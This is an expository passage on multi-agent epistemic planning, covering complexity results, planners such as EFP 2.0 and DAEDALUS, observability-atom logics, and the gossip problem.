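If separable actions can change facts, plan existence is PSPACE-complete. Plans may become exponentially long because facts can change back and forth, but a planner can discard each state once it has computed the next. The problem is at least as hard as classical planning, which is the special case with a single possible world. It becomes harder if an opponent chooses every other action. Maubert and colleagues show that it is then PSPACE-complete for public announcements and EXPTIME-complete for public actions that change facts.

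In the coin example, suppose A wants both B and C to know that she knows which side is up. She can open the box and peek while B and C watch, and both actions are separable. Her original goal also has depth 2, but it is harder because she must keep what she does secret from C. Separable actions cannot achieve it, because with S5 knowledge it needs more worlds than the two at the start.

### Plans of limited length

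Another version of the problem is to decide whether there is a plan of at most a given length. Bolander and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, with no restriction on statements about knowledge in the preconditions and postconditions. They count a limit of 30 steps as an input of size 30, reasoning that a planner needs enough memory to write down its plan.

The states can still become huge. If each of 30 actions doubles the number of worlds, two worlds grow to $2^{31}$, or about 2.1 billion. But a history of 31 symbols is enough to identify each world. To check $K_a φ$, the planner can go through the histories that $a$ considers possible one at a time, reusing the same memory. Each nested operator adds only a little memory, because the planner has to store just one more history. The problem is PSPACE-hard because the tasks that express "for every" and "there is" already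 have short plans.

### Is depth what makes such reasoning hard?

People reason about one another's beliefs every day, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Yet many cognitive scientists believe that computational models of this ability require more computation than a human brain could carry out. To make such claims precise, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, study an observer who sees a given sequence of actions and must decide whether a statement about someone's beliefs is true afterwards. This problem is PSPACE-complete even though the observer doesn't have to find a plan, and it remains so if all relations are those of S5 knowledge.

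They then ask which features of the input cause the difficulty. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a feature of size $k$ if an algorithm can solve it in time

$$f(k) · p(n),$$

where $n$ is the size of the input, $p$ is a polynomial and $f$ can be any computable function. All the rapid growth is then in $f(k)$, so the problem is manageable as long as $k$ is small, even if the input is large. Van de Pol and colleagues consider features such as the number of agents and the size of the preconditions. For most combinations, the problem is still intractable when all the chosen features are small, and for one it becomes tractable.

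A small depth is not enough to make the problem easy. Suppose A tosses $n$ coins, one after another, without looking at them. Each toss has two events that she cannot tell apart, so she ends up with $2^n$ possible worlds. Deciding whether she considers it possible that the coins satisfy a given formula is again the satisfiability problem, even though there is only one agent, each action has only two events, and the question has depth 1.

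Limiting both the number of actions and the number of events in each is enough to make checking a statement of any depth tractable. If there are $u$ actions with at most $e$ events each, the number of worlds grows by a factor of at most $e^u$, so five actions with three events each multiply it by at most 243. The observer can then write out the final state and check the statement in time polynomial in the state's size.

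In the table, $d$ is the depth of the goal:

| Restriction | Complexity of plan existence | What a deeper goal adds | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable actions that change no facts | NP-complete | a longer formula to check | Anne and Bill find out each other's numbers through announcements |
| Separable actions that may change facts | PSPACE-complete | a longer formula to check | A opens the box and peeks so that B and C know that she knows the side |
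| Preconditions about facts, no facts change | PSPACE-complete | up to $s^d$ repetitions of an action, but few extra digits | Two people each learn a secret without knowing that the other knows it |
| Plans of at most a given length, any conditions | PSPACE-complete | one more history in memory per level | A reaches her original goal in at most four steps |
| Preconditions and postconditions about facts | in $(d+1)$-EXPTIME, no matching lower bound known | up to one exponential per level | The generals reach shared knowledge of order $d$ |

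## How well do planners that search over possible worlds perform?

The complexity results describe the worst case. A planner may still solve a particular problem, such as the coin in the box, quickly if it keeps its states small and doesn't explore the same state twice. Most planners that work with possible worlds build on one simple search. In the conference talk *Epistemic Planning: Recent Advancements and Future Directions*, Burigana (2025) starts with this search and then describes later improvements.

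### The basic search

The planner keeps a queue of states, which at first contains only the initial state. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take the first state from the queue. If the goal formula holds there, return the actions that led to it.
2. For each action that can occur in this state, compute the next state by product update.
3. Shrink the new state by merging worlds that no formula can tell apart.
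4. If the new state has not come up before, add it to the end of the queue.

If the queue becomes empty, there is no plan. Since new states go to the end, the planner tries all plans with one action before any with two. This strategy is called breadth-first search, and the first plan it finds is always a shortest one.

If ten actions are possible in every state, there are a million sequences of six actions. A classical planner has the same problem, but an epistemic planner also has to build a structure of worlds and arrows for each sequence, evaluate formulas in it and keep it in memory for comparison with later states.

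### Merging worlds and recognising old states

Step 3, bisimulation contraction, merges all bisimilar worlds. Two worlds are bisimilar if they contain the same facts and, for each agent, every world the agent considers possible from one is bisimilar to some world the agent considers possible from the other. The result is the smallest state in which the same formulas are true. The planner can continue from this smaller state because product update turns bisimilar states into bisimilar states.

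Suppose the box is open and A peeks while B watches and C can't tell whether she peeked. This gives the four worlds $w_1$ to $w_4$ that satisfied A's goal. Now A peeks again in the same way. In each of the four worlds, either she sees the side that is up or nothing happens, so product update produces eight worlds. To find out which of them to merge, the planner first groups worlds with the same facts. It then splits a group whenever an agent's arrows from its worlds lead to different groups, and stops when there is nothing left to split. For the four worlds with heads, this happens:

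| Step | Groups | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $(w_1, e_h), (w_1, n), (w_3, e_h), (w_3, n)$ | the facts are the same |
| Round 1 | $(w_1, e_h), (w_1, n), (w_3, e_h)$ and, separately, $(w_3, n)$ | only at $(w_3, n)$ does A consider tails possible |
| Round 2 | no change | within each group, arrows lead to the same groups |

Whether A learned the side from the first peek, the second or both makes no difference. The four worlds with tails split in the same way, which leaves four groups and the same state as before the second peek. The planner recognises the repeated state and discards it. Without merging, every further peek of this kind would double the number of worlds, reaching 2,048 after ten peeks.

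Recognising an old state can be expensive. The same state may come up again with different names for its worlds, so a simple planner has to test the new state for bisimilarity with every state it has stored. Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann avoided this in a 2021 planner for robots that work with people. They number the groups and describe each world $w$ by a signature,

$$σ(w) = L(w) ∪ \{(i, n) : w R_i v \text{ for some } v \text{ in group } n\},$$

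where $L(w)$ is the set of facts at $w$. Their procedure numbers the groups by signature, in a fixed order, and uses these numbers as the names of the merged worlds. Bisimilar states then produce identical contracted states, so the planner only has to look a new state up in a table. According to Burigana, this planner performed better than a version without the technique.

### EFP 2.0

Newer planners are usually compared with EFP 2.0, which Fabiano, Burigana, Dovier and Pontelli presented in 2020. Like its 2018 predecessor, the Epistemic Forward Planner, it takes problems written in the action language of Baral and colleagues. It has two breadth-first search modes, one of which uses possible worlds, with contraction and a check for visited states.

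The other replaces worlds with "possibilities". A possibility consists of a list of facts and, for each agent, the set of possibilities that the agent considers possible. In the four-world state, the possibility for $w_1$ contains heads, a set for A whose only member is that same possibility, a set for B with two members and a set for C with all four. A possibility is determined by its contents, so bisimilar worlds correspond to the same possibility, and a new state can reuse parts of earlier ones.

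EFP 2.0 was faster than its predecessor in its developers' tests, especially when it used possibilities. However, its two representations are equivalent, so possibilities don't make the planning problem less complex, and in the worst case they save no space. Burigana criticizes the planner because it handles only part of what event models can describe and because its check for visited states takes a lot of computation.

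### Keeping only what matters up to a certain depth

Ordinary contraction preserves the truth value of every formula, however deeply nested. But a goal of depth 2 depends only on worlds at most two arrows from the actual one. In *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, Bolander, Burigana and Montali limit the planner's reasoning to formulas up to some depth $b$ and shrink each state as far as this limit allows.

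Merging only worlds that agree on all formulas up to depth $b$ can leave a state much larger than necessary. For example, the generals' state after three deliveries is a chain of five worlds, and with $b = 3$ none of them merge, because no two agree on all formulas up to depth 3. But a world at distance 2 from the actual one only needs to be correct for formulas up to depth 1, because reaching it uses up two of the knowledge operators in a formula of depth 3.

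A better method, which Bolander and Burigana call rooted contraction, therefore gives each world a remaining depth, which is $b$ minus its distance from the actual world. It drops any world that another world with more remaining depth can replace. For the generals, with the worlds numbered from the actual one, the result is:

| World | Facts | Remaining depth | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ (actual) | $d, m_b$ | 3 | yes |
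| $v_1$ | $d$ | 2 | yes |
| $v_2$ | $d$ | 1 | yes |
| $v_3$ | $d$ | 0 | no, only its facts matter, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ have the same ones |
| $v_4$ | none | −1 | no, it is too far away |

The smallest state that agrees with the original up to depth 3 has three worlds. But the arrow from $v_2$ to $v_3$ now needs a new target, which can be either $v_1$ or $v_2$. If the choice depends on the order in which the planner stores the worlds, the same situation can produce two different contracted states, and the planner will treat the second as new.

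Canonical contraction removes this ambiguity with signatures for each depth:

$$σ_0(w) = L(w), \qquad σ_{h+1}(w) = \big(L(w),\ \{σ_h(v) : w R_i v\} \text{ for each agent } i\big).$$

Two worlds have the same signature $σ_h$ exactly when they agree on all formulas up to depth $h$. The planner names each world by its signature, and where an arrow could have several targets, it chooses the one whose signature comes first in a fixed order. The contraction is still as small as possible, and states that agree up to depth $b$ now have identical contractions, so the planner can again check for a visited state with a simple lookup.

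### Raising the depth step by step

Carrying out an action can reduce the depth to which a contracted state is reliable. Suppose a contracted state agrees with the original state only up to depth 3, and an action has a precondition of depth 1. At a world two arrows from the actual one, the contracted state is reliable only up to depth 1, which is just enough to evaluate the precondition, and one arrow further it is not reliable enough. So after the action, the planner can trust the new state only up to depth 2. In general, an action whose conditions have depth $m$ reduces the reliable depth from $b$ to $b - m$.

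Actions with conditions about facts do not reduce the reliable depth. Other actions do not reduce it either as long as the contracted state agrees with the real one on all formulas, which is often true early in a plan, when states are still small. The planner tracks the reliable depth of each state and abandons a sequence of actions once it falls below the depth of the goal, because the planner could no longer determine whether the goal holds.

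The search begins with $b$ equal to the depth of the goal. If it finds no plan, the planner raises $b$ by one and searches again, keeping the states that were already exact. The planner therefore looks first for plans that require little reasoning about other agents.

Any plan it returns really does reach the goal, since it evaluates formulas only up to a depth at which the contracted state is reliable. If there is a plan with $ℓ$ actions, the planner is certain to find one at the latest when

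$$b = c · ℓ + g,$$

where $c$ is the greatest depth of any condition in the actions and $g$ is the depth of the goal. In Baral and colleagues' version of the coin example, an agent can peek only if she believes that the box is open, so $c = 1$. A's plan has four steps and her goal has depth 2, which gives $b = 6$. The planner may well succeed sooner, because this calculation assumes that every action uses up a level. If peeking depends only on facts, $c = 0$ and $b = 2$ is enough, however long the plan is.

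With $c = 0$, a failed search at the depth of the goal also proves that no plan exists. If conditions can be about knowledge, a failed search doesn't rule out a plan at a higher value of $b$, so when no plan exists the planner may keep raising $b$ forever. Each round ends if the planner checks for visited states. Otherwise, the generals could exchange messages endlessly within one round, and the planner would never reach the next value of $b$.

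### The cost of each further level

To bound the running time, *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* counts how many different contracted states there can be. With $p$ facts, there are $2^p$ signatures of depth 0. At each further depth, a signature combines a list of facts with a set of shallower signatures for each of the $k$ agents, so if $N_h$ is the number of signatures of depth $h$,

$$N_0 = 2^p, \qquad N_{h+1} = 2^{\,p + k N_h}.$$

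With one fact and three agents, as in the smallest version of the coin example, this gives 2 signatures at depth 0, 128 at depth 1 and $2^{385}$, a 116-digit number, at depth 2. Each level adds an exponential, and the search runs in $(b+1)$-EXPTIME. When conditions are about facts only, $b$ need not exceed the depth of the goal, and this upper bound matches the one Aucher and colleagues obtained with automata.

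If the number of agents, the number of facts and $b$ are all fixed, the running time grows only polynomially with the rest of the task, such as the number of actions. At depth 2, the search would still be impractical if the planner had to visit nearly all possible states. In most problems it reaches only a tiny fraction of them, so the bound is a poor guide to how long a typical search takes.

### How DAEDALUS compares

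The 2024 version of *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* gives an example that suits its method well. An agent has to turn on several switches. A different colleague must supervise her for each one, and the others don't notice when she turns it on. The agents can also tell each other which switches are on. The goal is only that all the switches are on, so it has depth 0. At $b = 0$ the planner ignores the conversations, whose preconditions are about knowledge, and shrinks every state to a single world. With eight switches, the planner took 16 seconds, while breadth-first search with ordinary contraction took five minutes. With nine, the planner took three minutes, and the breadth-first search had not finished after 30 minutes.

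The tested program did not yet check for visited states, which probably explains why one more switch raised its time from 16 seconds to three minutes. It treated the same switches turned on in a different order as a new case. Nine switches can be turned on in 362,880 orders, but there are only 512 combinations of switches that are on.

The version published in 2025 includes this check, in a planner named DAEDALUS, and reports "effective performance improvements" over EFP 2.0. Burigana gives the number of problems on which each method ran out of time:

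| Alternative to DAEDALUS's search | Timeouts of the alternative | Timeouts of DAEDALUS |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search with ordinary contraction | 104 | 44 |
| The same search without keeping track of which states are exact | 52 | 44 |
| The same search with rooted instead of canonical contraction | 170 | 44 |
| EFP 2.0 | 125 | 31 |

With rooted contraction (third row), the depth-bounded search timed out more often than plain breadth-first search, even though rooted contraction makes states just as small as canonical contraction does. Evidently the planner also needs a quick way to check whether it has already visited a state.

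The tests in the first three rows come from nine families of problems, including the coin in the box, the consecutive numbers puzzle and several about passing on gossip or secrets. The comparison with EFP 2.0 uses only six of these families and omits the consecutive numbers puzzle, presumably because EFP 2.0's input language lets agents announce only facts. DAEDALUS solved many more problems than EFP 2.0, but the two are separate programs, so some of the difference may come from how well each is written. The talk doesn't give the time limit or the total number of problems, so the share that DAEDALUS solved is unknown.

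### Estimating the distance to the goal

All these planners still search blindly, examining states in the order they come up. Classical planners owe much of their speed to heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal so that the planner can examine promising states first. Heuristics were later added to EFP 2.0. One counts how many parts of the goal already hold. A learned model chooses the best heuristic for each problem. Preliminary tests showed general improvements, but the planner no longer guarantees a shortest plan.

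Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, instead train a neural network to estimate the distance itself. An epistemic state is a graph, with worlds as nodes and arrows labelled by agents, and graph neural networks are made for such input. The network represents each world $v$ by a list of numbers $h_v$, which it updates in several rounds:

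$$h_v^{\text{new}} = φ\Big(h_v,\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} ψ(h_v, h_u, e_{uv})\Big).$$

Here $N(v)$ contains the neighbours of $v$, $e_{uv}$ encodes the label of the arrow between $u$ and $v$, and $φ$ and $ψ$ are small neural networks with learned weights. Each round makes a world's numbers depend on worlds one arrow further away, much as each added level of nesting does for a formula's truth value. Because the calculation includes $e_{uv}$, the network can treat A's arrows differently from B's. The same network works for graphs of any size, which is necessary because epistemic states can keep growing as a plan gets longer.

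The planner generates the training data. It explores a problem depth-first up to a fixed number of actions, skipping some branches, and gives every goal state a distance of 0. It then works backwards, giving each earlier state a distance one greater than that of the state after it. Each state is a separate training example, so one run can produce tens of thousands. Because the planner skips branches, it can miss a nearer goal and record a distance that is too high.

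The network also needs a numerical label for each world, and Briglia and colleagues compare three:

- Consecutive numbers, in the order in which worlds appear. These are cheap, but the same world can get a different number in another run.
- A hash, which is a number computed from the world's facts and a counter that separates worlds with the same facts. It is the same in every run, but two worlds that differ in one fact get unrelated numbers.
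- The full list of facts as zeros and ones, along with the counter. This preserves the most information, but the labels are longer and the network needs more data to learn from them.

Hashes worked best. The input also includes an encoding of the goal, because a network trained on states alone learned distances useful only for problems with the same goal.

Briglia and colleagues built the network into *deep*, a new version of EFP, and report that it scaled better than standard baselines. Wrong estimates affect the order in which the planner examines states, but they do limited harm because the planner checks the goal before it returns a plan. A heuristic doesn't shrink the states, so the planner still has to build and store each one it examines.

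### Formulas instead of worlds

A planner can also represent a state as a formula that describes what the agents believe. MEPK, a planner from 2017, does this for the logic of belief KD45 and can handle common knowledge. It rewrites every formula into a standard form that lets it quickly check whether two formulas match. The rewriting can make a formula exponentially longer, which Burigana considers one of the method's main weaknesses.

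A later version of MEPK discards states from which the goal can't be reached by looking for beliefs that an agent can no longer lose. In the coin example, once C has seen A peek, C knows that A knows which side is up. If no action can make C lose this knowledge, A can no longer reach her goal, and the planner need not examine any state that follows. Burigana lists other representations that have not yet been used in epistemic planners, including symbolic methods, which process large sets of states at once.

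*Decidable Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Feng and Lakemeyer, 2026) also uses formulas, in a version of the situation calculus, a logic for stating what is true after a sequence of actions. An action theory in this logic specifies when each action is possible and what it changes. A method called regression uses this theory to reason backwards. For example, "the box is open after the next action" becomes "the next action opens the box, or the box is open now and the next action does not close it". Repeating this step turns a question about the end of a plan into a question about the initial state, without building the states in between.

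In Feng and Lakemeyer's approach, agents also have theories about other agents' action theories, but only up to a fixed depth. For example, A might have a theory of how B thinks peeking works, and of how B thinks C thinks it works, but nothing deeper. Regression never produces a question beyond this depth, so the planning problem is decidable. Their algorithm finds a shortest plan.

DAEDALUS also limits the depth of reasoning, but raises the limit whenever a search fails. It can find plans that require reasoning of any depth, but it may never stop. Feng and Lakemeyer instead treat the limit as part of the problem definition. Their approach doesn't conflict with the undecidability results, which concern agents who can reason about one another to any depth.

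### A common set of tests

Most of these planners have been tested only on problems chosen by their own authors. The International Planning Competition has provided common tests for classical planners since 1998, and it added its first epistemic track for 2026, at the ICAPS conference in Dublin. The track's organisers, Burigana and Fabiano, designed EPDDL and also worked on several of the competing approaches.

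The International Epistemic Planning Competition ranks planners first by how many problems they solve correctly, then by how many they can handle at all, and then by the time and memory they use. After 30 April 2026, entrants could fix errors but not add features. The organisers gave them some sample problems for testing but kept the competition's domains secret so that nobody could tune a planner to them. Each team had to state which features of EPDDL its planner supports.

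Planners that don't use possible worlds may take part if they translate the problems into their own format. The organisers provide an EPDDL parser, a simple breadth-first planner to build on, and a validator that checks whether a plan reaches the goal. A planner may also answer that a problem has no solution. The validator cannot confirm this, because there is no plan to carry out, and the undecidability results rule out a general method for checking it.

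## Can facts about who sees what replace possible worlds?

A planner that uses possible worlds has to store every situation that some agent considers possible. A research group in Toulouse stores only the actual situation and facts about who can see what in it. What an agent considers possible then follows from what she does not see.

In earlier logics by van der Hoek, Wooldridge and colleagues, it is common knowledge which facts each agent sees, so A could never peek into the box in secret because everyone would know that she had seen the coin. Herzig, Lorini and Maffre (2015) therefore built on these logics in *A poor man's epistemic logic based on propositional assignment and higher-order observation* by adding facts about whether agents see what other agents see.

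### Observability atoms

An observability atom is a plain fact with any number of "sees" operators in front of it. With $h$ for "the coin lies heads up", some examples are:

- $S_A h$: A sees whether $h$ is true.
- $S_B S_A h$: B sees whether A sees whether $h$ is true.
- $JS\, h$: all the agents jointly see whether $h$ is true, as when they look at the coin together and notice one another looking.

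Seeing whether $h$ is true means knowing whether it is true or false, so $S_A h$ means the same as $Kw_A h$, "A knows whether $h$".

A state is the set of atoms that are true. At state $s$, agent $i$ considers state $s'$ possible if everything she sees at $s$ has the same truth value at $s'$:

$$s \sim_i s' \text{ if and only if, for every atom } α \text{ with } S_i α ∈ s:\; α ∈ s ⇔ α ∈ s'.$$

As before, an agent knows a formula if it is true in every state she considers possible. If $p$ is true and $i$ sees whether $p$, then $p$ is true in all those states. If she doesn't see whether $p$, at least one of them makes $p$ false. This gives

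$$K_i p ↔ p ∧ S_i p, \qquad K_i ¬p ↔ ¬p ∧ S_i p.$$

Nested knowledge reduces to atoms in the same way, starting from the innermost operator:

$$K_B K_A h \;↔\; K_B(h ∧ S_A h) \;↔\; h ∧ S_B h ∧ S_A h ∧ S_B S_A h.$$

*A Simple Account of Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (Cooper, Herzig and colleagues, 2016) shows that every formula of its logic, EL-OS, reduces to atoms combined using "and", "or" and "not". A later version, EL-O, allows only such combinations. *A Lightweight Epistemic Logic and its Application to Planning* (Cooper, Herzig and colleagues, 2021) shows that deciding whether an EL-O formula can be true is NP-complete, as it is for propositional logic.

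### How introspection is built in

Without a further condition, these states would not represent S5 knowledge, because indistinguishability could hold in one direction only. Suppose no atoms are true. A then sees nothing and considers every state possible, including one where the coin lies heads up and she sees this. But in that second state she does not consider the first possible, because $h$ is false in the first.

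The remedy is to require that agents always see whether they see something. Every state must contain $S_A S_A h$ and every other atom in which the same agent's operator appears twice in a row. In the state with no other atoms, A then sees that she does not see the coin, so she no longer considers the second state possible. This condition makes indistinguishability an equivalence relation, as S5 requires.

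A planner never has to store the infinitely many atoms with such repetitions, because they are always true and it can replace them with "true" wherever they occur. As long as joint seeing is left out, the atoms without repetitions are logically independent, so any set of them describes a possible state.

With three agents and one fact, there are ten atoms without repetitions up to depth 2: the fact itself, three of depth 1 and six of depth 2. They allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states, compared with $2^{385}$ possible-worlds states of any kind for the same agents, fact and depth.

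### The coin as a list of atoms

In atoms, A's goal in the coin example becomes

$$S_A h \;∧\; S_B S_A h \;∧\; ¬S_C S_A h.$$

Suppose the coin lies heads up, the box is open, and A and B are looking but C is not. Nobody has peeked yet, and all three know this. Besides the plain facts, the relevant atoms are:

| Atom | Before A peeks | After A peeks | What it means afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_A h$ | false | true | A knows the side |
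| $S_B h$, $S_C h$ | false | false | B and C do not know the side |
| $S_B S_A h$ | true | true | B knows that A knows |
| $S_C S_A h$ | true | false | C does not know whether A knows |
| $S_A S_B h$, $S_A S_C h$, $S_B S_C h$, $S_C S_B h$ | true | true | A, B and C know that B and C do not know the side |

The peek changes only two atoms. $S_B S_A h$ stays true, but before the peek it means that B knows A does not know the side, and afterwards it means that he knows she does. Herzig (2024) points out in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision in a Lightweight Logic* that these atoms have a dual use, because an agent who sees something also sees when it changes, unless the action itself takes that sight away. The peek therefore has to remove $S_C S_A h$, or C would learn about the peek without looking.

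We can still recover the possible worlds from the list. C sees neither $h$ nor $S_A h$, so C considers all four combinations of their truth values possible. B sees $S_A h$ but not $h$ and considers two possible, while A sees both and considers only one possible. These are the same worlds each agent considered possible from $w_1$ in the four-world state that first satisfied A's goal.

C ends up unsure whether A has peeked, whereas in the story C suspects nothing. The atoms express knowledge, so they cannot represent C's false belief.

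### Actions and the cost of planning

An action has a precondition and a list of conditional effects, each of which adds or removes atoms. A can peek if the box is open and she is looking. Her peek has these effects, where $j$ stands for B or C:

| Condition before the peek | Atom added | Atom removed |
|---|---|---|
| none | $S_A h$ | |
| $j$ is looking | $S_j S_A h$ | |
| $j$ is not looking and A does not yet see $h$ | | $S_j S_A h$ |

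The last condition prevents C from forgetting. If A had already peeked in front of C, a second peek while C looked away would change nothing. Opening the box, distracting and signalling change only plain facts, so an ordinary classical planner can find the four-step plan.

Each atom in the task becomes an ordinary fact, and the result is a classical planning problem of about the same size, so plan existence can be decided with polynomial memory. Classical planning is the special case without "sees" operators and is already PSPACE-hard, so the problem is PSPACE-complete. States cannot grow as the generals' chain of worlds did, because actions only switch a fixed, finite list of atoms on and off.

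However, that size depends on how many atoms the modeller has to write down. With three agents, there are 9 atoms with "sees" operators about the coin up to depth 2, but 3,069 up to depth 10. If the actions have to update all these atoms, the action descriptions grow exponentially with depth. Even A's cautious goal of knowing that C does not know requires an atom of depth 3, $S_A S_C S_A h$, and action effects that keep it up to date.

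Cooper and colleagues tested the translation on an example much like the coin. A student wants to read an exam in a teacher's office and leave without the teacher knowing. If the teacher sometimes leaves the door open, the planner finds a four-step plan: the teacher opens the door, and the student goes in, reads the exam and goes out.

If the teacher always locks the door when she leaves, there is no plan. A student who goes in while the teacher is there and stays after she has left can read the exam unseen, but can't get out until the teacher returns and discovers it. The paper's explanation, that the student can't read the exam unseen, overlooks this case.

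Cooper and colleagues also need an artificial rule in the example, which forbids the teacher to leave the office once the student has read the exam. Leaving removes the atom representing that she sees whether the student knows the exam, so without the rule she would forget what she had seen. They attribute this awkwardness to using knowledge instead of belief.

### Joint observation

EL-O represents common knowledge with the operator $JS$, and planning with this operator remains PSPACE-complete. The atom $JS\,p$ means that all agents jointly see whether $p$ is true, so $p$ is common knowledge exactly when $p ∧ JS\,p$ holds. It implies that each agent sees whether $p$ is true, that each sees that each sees it, and so on, so adding $JS\,p$ to a state makes infinitely many other atoms true. An action that removes $S_1 S_2 p$ must also remove $JS\,p$ and $JS\,S_2 p$, because either would imply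 it.

In EL-O, $JS$ always refers to the whole group, but Perrotin (2025), in *A Logical Analysis of Hanabi*, needed common knowledge for smaller groups. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Suppose players 1 and 2 together hold all five cards numbered 5. Players 3, 4 and 5 can see this, so it is common knowledge among them that none of their own cards is a 5, but this common knowledge does not extend to players 1 and 2.

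Perrotin defines joint observation for any group, but then some atoms must be true because others are absent. Describing such states finitely is still an open problem in general. She shows that atoms up to depth 2 are enough for Hanabi, which makes the states finite again.

### The gossip problem

In the gossip problem, each of $n$ agents knows one secret. Two agents at a time can talk by telephone, and in each call they share everything they know. The problem is to find how many calls it takes for everyone to learn all the secrets. Herzig (2020), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Epistemic Planning*, proposes it as a standard test for epistemic planning because the calls change only what agents know.

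For four or more agents, mathematicians proved in the 1970s that $2(n-2)$ calls are enough and that fewer are not. Herzig and Maffre (2017), in *How to share knowledge by gossiping*, extend the goal to depth $k$, where "everyone knows that", repeated $k$ times, applies to all the secrets. In a call, the agents then also have to pass on what they know about one another's knowledge. For $n ≥ 4$, the smallest number of calls is

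$$(k+1)(n-2).$$

Four agents therefore need 4 calls for depth 1, 6 for depth 2 and 8 for depth 3. A protocol from Cooper, Herzig and colleagues (2016), in *Simple epistemic planning*, achieves this by alternating between two pairs of calls:

| Calls | Result | Calls so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | everyone knows two secrets | 2 |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | everyone knows all the secrets ($k = 1$) | 4 |
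| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | everyone knows that everyone knows them ($k = 2$) | 6 |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | everyone knows that too ($k = 3$) | 8 |

After the second pair of calls, for example, agent 1 knows that she and agent 4 have all the secrets, and agent 3 knows that he and agent 2 do. When agents 1 and 3 talk again, both learn that all four agents have every secret.

Fewer calls can't be enough. Before the call that completes depth $k$, nobody can know that everyone has reached this depth, because it isn't true yet. Right after it, only the two callers know. Each later call can inform at most one of the other $n - 2$ agents, so each further level takes at least $n - 2$ more calls.

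Each level thus adds the same number of calls, although the number of statements the agents have to know grows exponentially. Cooper and colleagues also work out the costs of other ways to communicate. In their one-way messages, as with e-mail, the sender learns nothing, not even whether the other has read the message. If calls can take place at the same time, they count rounds instead. For four agents who can all contact one another, this gives:

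| Communication | General formula | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ | $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | $(k+1)(n-2)$ | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| One-way messages | $(k+1)(n-1)$ | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Rounds of simultaneous calls, $n$ even | $k(\lceil \log_2 n \rceil - 1) + 1$ | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If $n$ is odd, one agent is idle in every round, and the agents need $k\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ rounds. Seven agents therefore need $3k + 1$ rounds, but eight need only $2k + 1$.

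The formula for telephone calls does not cover groups of two or three agents. Two agents need only one call at any depth, and three need $k + 2$. It also applies only when agents notice just their own calls. If agents share a clock and everyone knows the protocol, the first $2(n-2)$ calls make all the secrets common knowledge. Without a clock, no number of calls can make the secrets common knowledge among more than two agents.

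The depth of knowledge agents can reach also depends on what they may say. Van Ditmarsch and Gattinger (2024), in *You can only be lucky once*, make precise the old observation that agents who share only the secrets, and not who knows them, cannot reach arbitrary depths. If they notice only their own calls, the limit is depth 2.

### When some agents must not learn a secret

If the goal lists only things that agents should know, a planner can find a solution in polynomial time whenever there is one. Calls never destroy knowledge, so extra calls can't undo progress toward the goal. The planner only has to check that the agents named in each part of the goal can reach one another through some chain of calls.

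If the goal also requires that some agents not know certain things, deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete, even at depth 1. The order of calls now matters, because an agent who has learned a secret passes it on in every later call. The problem stays in NP because a plan never needs more than $md(n-1)$ calls, where $m$ is the number of statements in the goal and $d$ is its depth. Any unnecessary calls can be left out without revealing a secret to anyone.

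Suppose agent 1 must not learn agent 2's secret, but everyone should otherwise know everything. At depth 1, agent 1 can first call everyone except agent 2 and then make no more calls while the others share all the secrets. Herzig and Maffre show that no solution exists with four agents if agents 1 and 3 must not learn each other's secret, because anyone who has talked to one of them can no longer talk to the other.

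The first of these goals also becomes unreachable at depth 2 if every other statement up to that depth has to hold. Agent 1 would have to see whether agent 3 knows agent 2's secret without knowing the secret herself. The logic allows this, and B is in this position when he watches A peek. But Cooper and colleagues prove that telephone calls can't create this situation, because an agent can't learn from them that someone else knows a secret without also learning the secret.

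Some goals become reachable if agents can change their secrets, as one changes a password. Suppose agent 1 wants to know agent 2's secret without agent 2 knowing hers. A call alone isn't enough, because it reveals both secrets, but she can change hers after the call. The problem remains NP-complete.

### "The key is in box 1 or box 2"

Suppose someone tells an agent only that a key is in box 1 or box 2. Let $p$ mean that it is in box 1 and $q$ that it is in box 2. If she sees neither $p$ nor $q$, their truth values vary independently in the states she considers possible, so in one of them both are false. She therefore cannot know that one of them is true. In this logic,

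$$K_i(p ∨ q) ↔ K_i p ∨ K_i q.$$

If facts about who sees what replace possible worlds, an agent who knows that the key is in one of two boxes always knows which one. This makes sense if she learns only by looking, but not if she can also learn from what others tell her or by reasoning.

The loss affects several of the earlier puzzles. In the consecutive numbers puzzle, Anne has 2 and knows from the rule that Bill has 1 or 3. In the muddy children puzzle, the father announces that at least one child is muddy without saying which. The atoms can't represent what Anne knows from the rule or what the children learn from the announcement, and the solutions depend on this knowledge.

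Perrotin works around this problem in Hanabi, where a card has one of five colours. In this representation, a player cannot know that a card is "blue or red", but she can know that it is not white, not green and not yellow. If she then learns that it is not blue either, a special reasoning action makes the atom "she sees whether the card is red" true. The same method would work for a fixed list of boxes. The modeller has to write each kind of inference into the action in advance, but can also limit how many steps of reasoning the players perform, so that, unlike agents in possible-worlds models, they do not know every consequence of what they know.

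Another restricted language uses epistemic literals, in which "knows that" and "not" may stand in front of a fact but "and" and "or" may not appear inside. It too excludes $K_i(p ∨ q)$. It also excludes "I don't know whether $p$, but I know that you know whether $p$", because "you know whether" hides an "or":

$$¬K_i p ∧ ¬K_i ¬p ∧ K_i(K_j p ∨ K_j ¬p).$$

People are in this position whenever they ask someone a question, and so is B once A has peeked. In observability atoms, it is written $¬S_i p ∧ S_j p ∧ S_i S_j p$. But epistemic literals can express some things that the atoms can't. For example, agent $i$ may know that agent $j$ does not know that $p$ is true, written $K_i ¬K_j p$, without knowing whether this is because $p$ is false or because $j$ can't see it.

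### Adding false beliefs

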